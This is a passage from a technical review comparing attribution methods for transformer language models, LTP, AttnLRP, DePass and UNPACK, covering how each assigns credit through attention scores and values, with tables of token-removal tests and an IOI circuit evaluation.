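By default, $\mu_V$ is 0.5 and the other two weights are 0.25 each. The method also splits credit equally between the two factors of a gated MLP. For the query and key paths, Jantsch and colleagues use AttnLRP's expansion of the softmax. With the default weights, the example head gets the same attributions as under AttnLRP, 1.5 for the value and 0.41 for the score, and the two methods' formulas for attention agree in general. Much of the contribution is therefore a more efficient way to arrange the calculation.

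The test of LTP replaced the embeddings of either the top-ranked tokens or all the others with zeros, and averaged the right answer's probability over different cut-offs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives the average with the other tokens zeroed minus the average with the top-ranked tokens zeroed, in percentage points. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method by Ferrando and Voita, uses ALTI's measure of closeness, which can't mark a token as lowering the answer's score.

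| Method | Known_1000 | SQuAD | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP scores highest throughout the table, and Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on other models. The table is still weak evidence for sending credit through the attention scores, because DePass also differs from LTP in how it treats MLPs, and AttnLRP, the obvious comparison, is missing. On SQuAD, averaging the raw attention weights came within 2.4 points of LTP. On film reviews, surprisingly, keeping the tokens DePass ranked highest preserved less of the answer than removing them did. This may be partly because its softmax rule gives every token a minimum share, which could matter in long texts, but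 DePass did not have this problem on SQuAD, whose paragraphs are also long.

A more direct test varies the weights inside LTP. Jantsch and colleagues gradually moved credit from queries, keys and gates to values and the ungated factor. Token rankings on Known_1000 were best when values and the ungated factor received 50–70% of the credit. At 100%, LTP would freeze attention patterns and gates, so this result supports giving the scores and gates some credit. For ranking heads and neurons, however, the best share was about 20%. If the weights described how much each factor contributes to the model's computation, they should not depend on what is being ranked. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

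Rankings of heads and neurons gave mixed results on removal tests. LTP had the best total on Known_1000, but on IOI it scored 86.9, below the 92.9 from ranking heads by activation size. With only LTP's top-ranked components active, the probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as components with the opposite effect were restored. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this partly to explaining a logit instead of a probability.

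Over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IOI, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, which replaces each head's output and reruns the model. Among the heads with a noticeable effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. This is stronger support than any ranking of tokens because it checks signs and, to some extent, sizes, but it covers only one task.

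Like AttnLRP, LTP loses credit at every softmax. Jantsch and colleagues describe the loss as small, about 2.3% per layer. They report a gap of 0.73 between the sum of the scores and the logit on a normalized scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Losing 2.3% of the logit in each of 32 layers would total about 74%. If the gap is relative to the logit, the token scores add up to only about a quarter of it. Such scores may rank tokens well, but they can't be read as shares of the logit, which is how Hong and colleagues read DePass scores.

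### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues argue that the meaning of an LRP score is unclear because different LRP rules give different scores. Their method, UNPACK, tries to derive a single account from two properties of transformers: the residual stream is a sum, and both attention and MLPs look up values. An attention head selects positions, and an MLP selects neurons. UNPACK holds these selections and the normalization scales at their recorded values and traces credit backwards.

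When credit reaches a head, UNPACK divides it among the attended positions by how much each one contributed to the output. It then splits each position's credit equally among a key branch, a query branch and a value branch. On the key and query branches, components share the credit in proportion to how much they added to the attention score. Freezing fixes how much each position contributed, but the scores still receive credit for selecting the positions.

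The equal thirds are a convention, and they divide the example head's credit very differently, giving 1 to the value and 2 to the score. The table compares the rules for the original score of ln 3 and for the nearly certain head, whose score is ln 99.

| Rule | ln 3: value | ln 3: score | ln 99: value | ln 99: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen pattern) | 3 | 0 | 3.96 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, and LTP by default | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.98 | 0.09 |
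| UNPACK | 1 | 2 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
| Drop when removed | 3 | 1 | 3.96 | 1.96 |

UNPACK avoids saturation because it never uses the softmax's slope, but for the same reason it doesn't account for whether a score made any difference. If a component adds ln 3 to both scores, attention is split evenly, as it would be without the component. The output is 2, and UNPACK still sends two thirds of it to the scores, while AttnLRP gives the component zero. Chen and colleagues account for softmax's invariance to such shifts in a separate measure of how strongly one component influences another's attention, which uses only the variation in the first component's contributions across positions.

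That separate measure predicted the effects of ablation well. The test, run on Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, removed a component's output from what all later attention blocks read, or from what all later MLPs read, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This result supports the influence scores but not the equal thirds, which those scores don't use.

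#### A known circuit as the test

UNPACK labels each step as key, query or value, so one can check it against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers established by intervention which branch carries which signal. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads read this information from the second "Bob" and change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend to "Alice" rather than "Bob".

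Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the relevant heads on 100 prompts. Among the query inputs to the name movers, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first and appeared in every case. Among the key inputs, the best S-inhibition head ranked tenth and appeared in 48% of cases. UNPACK also placed the expected heads near the top for the other two connections they checked, one through values and one through keys. A method that freezes the attention pattern can't distinguish between keys and queries.

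These rankings exclude first-layer components, which would otherwise fill many of the top places. Chen and colleagues suspected that these components contribute on every prompt, like a bias, whether or not the model is doing the task. They compared the IOI prompts with controls in which no name repeats. On the controls, heads from the known circuit appeared far less often among the contributors, while the first-layer components kept their places. A high UNPACK score on a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a component matters for the task. The comparison requires a matched control, which isn't available for some tasks.

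Removal tests were less informative about the value of the extra branches. On the GPT-2 Small sentences where AttnLRP's area was 0.066, UNPACK reached 0.085, but Information Flow Routes reached 0.084 without giving the attention scores any credit. UNPACK depends on a safeguard that limits credit when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Without it, token rankings fell to chance level, although its exact setting made little difference.

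The repeated name allows a sharper test, because the second "Bob" makes the model less likely to predict "Bob" largely by changing where later heads attend. Chen and colleagues measured how much credit the second "Bob" gets for the prediction of "Bob". For comparison, they used control prompts to measure the credit a name gets for the prediction of the same name when it isn't repeated, and for the prediction of an unrelated name. The index in the last column is 0 if repetition makes no difference and 1 if it reduces the credit to the level of an unrelated name. The other figures are percentages of all positive credit.

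| Method | Name not repeated | Second mention | Unrelated name | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |

Even CP-LRP shows most of the suppression, presumably because the name movers already attend elsewhere in the recorded attention patterns. The two methods that send credit through the attention scores show more suppression, as expected from the circuit. UNPACK has a higher index than AttnLRP, but Chen and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the right amount of suppression, so the higher index doesn't make UNPACK better. In Pythia models of five sizes, UNPACK always gave the second mention less credit than the first, and in three of them the second mention's credit was negative.
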